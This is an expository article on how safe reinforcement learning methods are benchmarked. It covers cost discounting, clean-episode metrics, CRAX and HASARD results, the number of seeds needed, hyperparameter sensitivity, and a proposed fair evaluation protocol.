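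With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted constraint in the definition is much looser than the undiscounted one used in the tests. A policy with an average cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted total of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, which just meets the limit of 25. Its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 250, ten times the limit.

Most of the methods avoid this problem because, during training, they compare the cost per step with the limit divided by the episode length. But the mismatch may have hurt PPO-Sauté, which adds the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues proposed, and discounts that budget with a factor of 0.99. On Point Goal, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, plain PPO has a cost of about 100 per episode, or 0.1 per step. Its discounted total is about 10, so a discounted budget of 25 would not restrain it. PPO-Sauté's cost was 94. When Tomilin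 and colleagues raised the budget's discount factor to 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2 and the return fell from 35 to slightly below zero. Neither result shows how well the method could perform with an undiscounted budget of 25.

### Counting clean episodes

The method in *SB-TRPO* aims for no violations at all, so the paper adds two measures that depend on clean episodes, those with zero cost. For N episodes with returns Rᵢ and costs Cᵢ, they are

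safety probability = (1/N) Σ 1(Cᵢ = 0),

safe return = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1(Cᵢ = 0).

The first is the share of clean episodes. The second is the average return if every episode with a violation counts as zero.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A earns a reward of 100 in every episode, has a mean cost of 20 and completes 60 percent of its episodes without a violation. Method B earns 80 in every episode, has a mean cost of 5 and completes 95 percent without a violation.

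| Measure | A | B | Better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return, if the mean cost may be up to 25 | 100 | 80 | A |
| Return, if the mean cost may be up to 10 | not permitted | 80 | B |
| Safe return | 60 | 76 | B |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 50 | 100 | A |

The last row assumes that all of a method's violating episodes are equally bad. Under that assumption, 40 percent of A's episodes have a cost of 50 each, which gives a mean of 20, and 5 percent of B's episodes have a cost of 100 each, which gives a mean of 5. The first row suits harms that add up, such as wear, while the share of episodes without violations suits collisions.

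Safe return also doesn't work as a safety requirement, because a high enough return can make up for any number of violations. On Car Circle, where a car circles inside a boundary, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a safe return of 11 and completed 81 percent of episodes without violations, while SB-TRPO had a safe return of 7.5 and completed 99 percent without violations. Ranking by safe return alone would favour TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, even though it had violations in almost one episode in five.

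When returns are negative, a violation improves the safe return, because episodes with violations count as zero. An agent that earns −2 in every episode has a safe return of −2 if all its episodes are clean, but −1 if only half are. *SB-TRPO* guards against misleading comparisons by highlighting the safest method only among those with a positive safe return, and the highest safe return only among methods with at least 50 percent clean episodes.

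### Most wins or most often safe

CRAX contains eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The tasks include driving, pushing and circling, as well as a humanoid that must stay under a low ceiling, a walker that must not step on certain areas, and a six-legged "spider" that must walk with some of its feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and averaged the results over 128 episodes. In the table, a win means the highest return among the methods with a cost below 25, and the last column is the share of the 24 task versions on which a method's cost was below 25.

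| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-Cost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | adjusts the multiplier by Stooke and colleagues' rule | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
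| FOCOPS | bounds the expected cost within small policy updates | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | switches between raising return and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

P3O won most often but exceeded the limit on seven of the 24 versions. PPO-Lagrangian won only twice but exceeded the limit on just one version, by 0.3. P3O would be a sensible first choice for a designer who can test several methods on a task and discard the unsafe results, but PPO-Lagrangian would be better for someone who has to rely on a single method to stay within the limit.

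A win can also mean very little. On the hardest version of the spider task, P3O won with a return of 0.1, while every other safe method had 0.0. PPO, which ignores costs, won on two versions because even the policy with the highest return had a cost below 25. Those two versions compare how well the methods earn reward, not how well they handle a constraint.

Tiny differences in cost decided other wins. On the easiest version of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 made it unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If costs of up to 27 counted as safe, four of the 24 winners would change. P3O would have seven wins, FOCOPS six and CRPO five. CRPO would be safe on 88 percent of the versions instead of 58 percent. Many of these methods steer their cost towards the limit, so many results end up close to it, and whether they count as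 safe under a strict cut-off then depends on noise.

The table covers only the final policies. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods went over the limit during training at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average, but it overshot the most on every task with violations except Point Circle. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its average overshoot was larger than the whole budget. P3O's eight wins would be less attractive if the robots had trained in the real world.

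### How many training runs are enough?

Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the agent's random choices. Tomilin and colleagues measured this variation by training every method with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each task and calculating 95 percent confidence intervals for the final scores. On average, the interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. Further seeds narrowed it only slowly. With ten, it was about ±5 percent for Point Goal and Point Circle but still about ±30 percent for Point Push and two of the walking tasks, where an agent occasionally learns nothing useful.

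Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Averages over seeds can hide unsafe policies. If five runs have a cost of 5 and five have a cost of 40, the mean is 22.5, so the method counts as safe under a limit of 25 even though half of its policies exceed the limit. Something similar seems to have happened in *SB-TRPO*, where TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a safety probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 over five seeds on a hopping robot's speed-limit task. Three runs that were always safe and two that were never safe would give about these numbers.

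### Settings and code

The ranking in CRAX also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with safety. PPO's clip setting ε limits how far one update can usefully change the probability of an action. The main comparison used 0.3, a default that other developers had tuned for robots without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues later tried other values on the easiest version of Point Push, with three seeds each:

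| Method | Return, ε = 0.3 | Return, ε = 0.1 | Cost, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 81 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31 | 81 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34 | 82 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which does not use ε, had a return of 50 in the same test, so changing ε for the other methods moved FOCOPS from first place to last. In tests of FOCOPS's own settings, its best return was 71. Its three wins on Point Push may be due more to the default ε than to how it handles costs. Under the strict cut-off, though, only PPO-Lagrangian would count as safe with the better ε setting.

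Different implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on ten tasks, and their ratios of return to cost were 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all three kept the cost within the limit, but their returns were 71, 5 and 36 percent of PPO's. A new method can easily beat CPO if the comparison uses the weakest implementation.

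Safety methods usually build on an ordinary learning algorithm, and the choice of algorithm also affects the results. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses a benchmark based on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only first-person images. In one task, the agent has to collect health items and avoid harmful ones. With Stooke and colleagues' multiplier rule, an agent based on PPO earned 38.2 and one based on TRPO earned 10.4, at nearly the same cost. Without any constraint, PPO and TRPO were much closer, at 50.8 and 45.7. A test that pairs one safety method with PPO and another with TRPO therefore can't show which method handles the constraint better.

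A penalty in the reward needs a weight, and the HASARD experiments show how sensitive the results are to that weight. Tomilin and colleagues tried four weights, multiplying the cost by each before subtracting it from the reward. The table shows results for the item-collecting task and for a task in which the agent climbs down a cave and long falls hurt it.

| Weight on cost | Items: return | Items: cost | Cave: return | Cave: cost |
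| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 609.7 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 441.6 | 399.1 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 196.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 203.5 | 1.2 |

In the cave, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the cost from 399 to 2.3. This resembles the earlier one-state example, where the best policy switches abruptly once the weight on cost passes a threshold. On the item task, a weight of 2 made the agent stop collecting items altogether.

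Changing the unit of cost has the same effect as changing the weight. If the designers of the cave had counted two units of cost per point of lost health, a weight of 0.5 would have led to the careful agent. The main tests in both HASARD and CRAX use a weight of 1, which the HASARD paper calls arbitrary, so they say little about how well a tuned penalty would do. (The returns in this table are comparable only with one another. With a weight of 0.1, the agent earned almost twice as much on the item task as PPO did in the main results without any penalty, so the conditions were probably different.)

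### Testing at a limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* compares its method with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and sets the cost limit of all ten to zero. It argues that a positive limit describes the wrong problem if every violation is a catastrophe. This is a good reason to score all the methods on violations, but a weaker reason to set the limit inside each algorithm to zero, because most of these algorithms were designed for a positive one. With a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can never fall, as in the CAPSULE tests. CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost whenever it cannot find a policy within the limit close to its current one, and at a limit of zero it may do so for much of its training.

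SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible in that step, and it uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. In the paper's experiments, β was set to 0.75 for all tasks after values between 0.6 and 0.9 were tried, while the other methods kept their library's default settings.

The paper also includes repeats of some of the tests with a limit of 15. The table shows the results for CPO and for C-TRPO, a related method. Each cell lists the safe return, then the share of clean episodes.

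| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer with speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% | 1.6, 68% | 48, 98% |
| CPO, limit 0 | 0.96, 99% | −1.3, 86% | −3.8, 99% |
| CPO, limit 15 | 8.3, 54% | 0.29, 69% | 0.001, 0.1% |
| C-TRPO, limit 0 | 0.54, 97% | −2.2, 88% | −18, 97% |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 11, 69% | 1.2, 66% | 0.05, 0.9% |

With a limit of zero, C-TRPO looks almost useless on Car Circle. With a limit of 15, it has a higher safe return than SB-TRPO, but 31 percent of its episodes contain a violation. On the swimming task, almost every episode contains a violation at the higher limit.

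*SB-TRPO* concludes that raising the limit from zero to 15 makes the other methods less safe without improving their returns enough. But the paper estimates that learning requires a cost of about 17 on the hardest driving tasks and well below 1 on the circling and speed-limit tasks. A limit of 15 was therefore much too loose for two of the three tasks in the table, and the paper does not report results for CPO or C-TRPO at a limit of 0.5 or 2. A fairer test would score every method on clean episodes and tune each method's internal limit with as many trials as were used to tune β in SB-TRPO.

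The comparison also depends on what happens after a violation. In one version of HASARD, the limit is zero and a violation either ends the episode or destroys most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks in this version, because exploring was penalized too heavily. In the sixth, the cave, it learned to climb down without a harmful fall and earned 194, while PPO earned 38 because its episodes ended with the first long drop. Under the usual rules, PPO had earned more than PPO-Lagrangian in the cave.

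### A protocol

These problems suggest a list of things that a tester should do:

1. State one constraint for all methods, including the number of steps it covers, whether it discounts costs, and whether it applies to each trained policy or to their average.
2. List what each method knows in advance, such as the equations of motion, a formula for the constraint, or a safe fallback policy.
3. Count all data and all violations, including those spent on building models, safety value functions and filters.
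4. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, treat its internal cost limit as one of the settings to tune, and use new seeds for the final test.
5. Report the computing time for training and for each decision.
6. Repeat the test at several limits, and report the return, the mean cost and the share of clean episodes for each.

The third item can change a result completely. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, distinguish violations during training from those of the final policy and report totals for training. In one task, a simulated hand has to turn a pen, and dropping it counts as a failure. The hand dropped it about 6,700 times during training with CPO. Their method estimates how many steps away the next failure is and adds this estimate to the state. In one test, they trained the estimator on a button-pressing task and reused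 it for driving to a goal. A full count for the second task would include the violations from the first, or a share of them if other tasks also use the estimator. The same applies to the two million steps that Oh and colleagues used for their safety policy before the main comparison.

Computing time can differ greatly even when the amount of data is the same. In *SB-TRPO*, each round of updates took about 270 times as long with PPO-Lagrangian as with SB-TRPO, mainly because SB-TRPO's default version does not train a critic. In CRAX, a run of 500 million steps on one task took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC. For a safety filter, which has to meet control deadlines, the time per decision may matter more than training time.

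CRAX partly addresses the sixth item. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced the return much more than raising it by 10 increased it, as one would expect if the best return is a concave function of the limit. They varied the limit for only one method, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking of methods would change. Mani and colleagues use limits of 1 and 10, so their results are hard to compare directly with those at 25.

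### Should every method get the same information?

One objection to equal treatment is that it handicaps methods designed to use a model. A predictive controller cannot plan without one, and if it has to learn the model from the same samples as PPO, the test measures model learning as much as control. Giving PPO the equations of motion does not make the test equal either, because PPO cannot use them directly.

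A tester can respond by grouping methods into information classes and ranking them only within each class. For the braking car, the classes might be:

| Class | What the driver knows before training |
| --- | --- |
| Samples only | nothing, but observes the state, the reward and any crash |
| Approximate model | how speed and distance normally change, and a rough range for how often the brakes slip |
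| Exact model | the equations and the exact slip probability |

A driving controller with an exact model can calculate the safe set before the first episode, while one that has only samples must crash to find the set's boundary. Comparing their crash counts would therefore measure the value of the model, not of the algorithm.

A class can include both controllers and learning agents. For example, PPO trained in a simulator built from an approximate model belongs in the same class as a predictive controller that plans with the same model, including its errors. The formulas in safe-control-gym make it possible to compare the two, whereas the CRAX tests include no model-based methods.

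Someone choosing a method for a particular machine will still want to compare across classes. That comparison should count both the effort of building and checking a model and the crashes of an agent that learns without a model.
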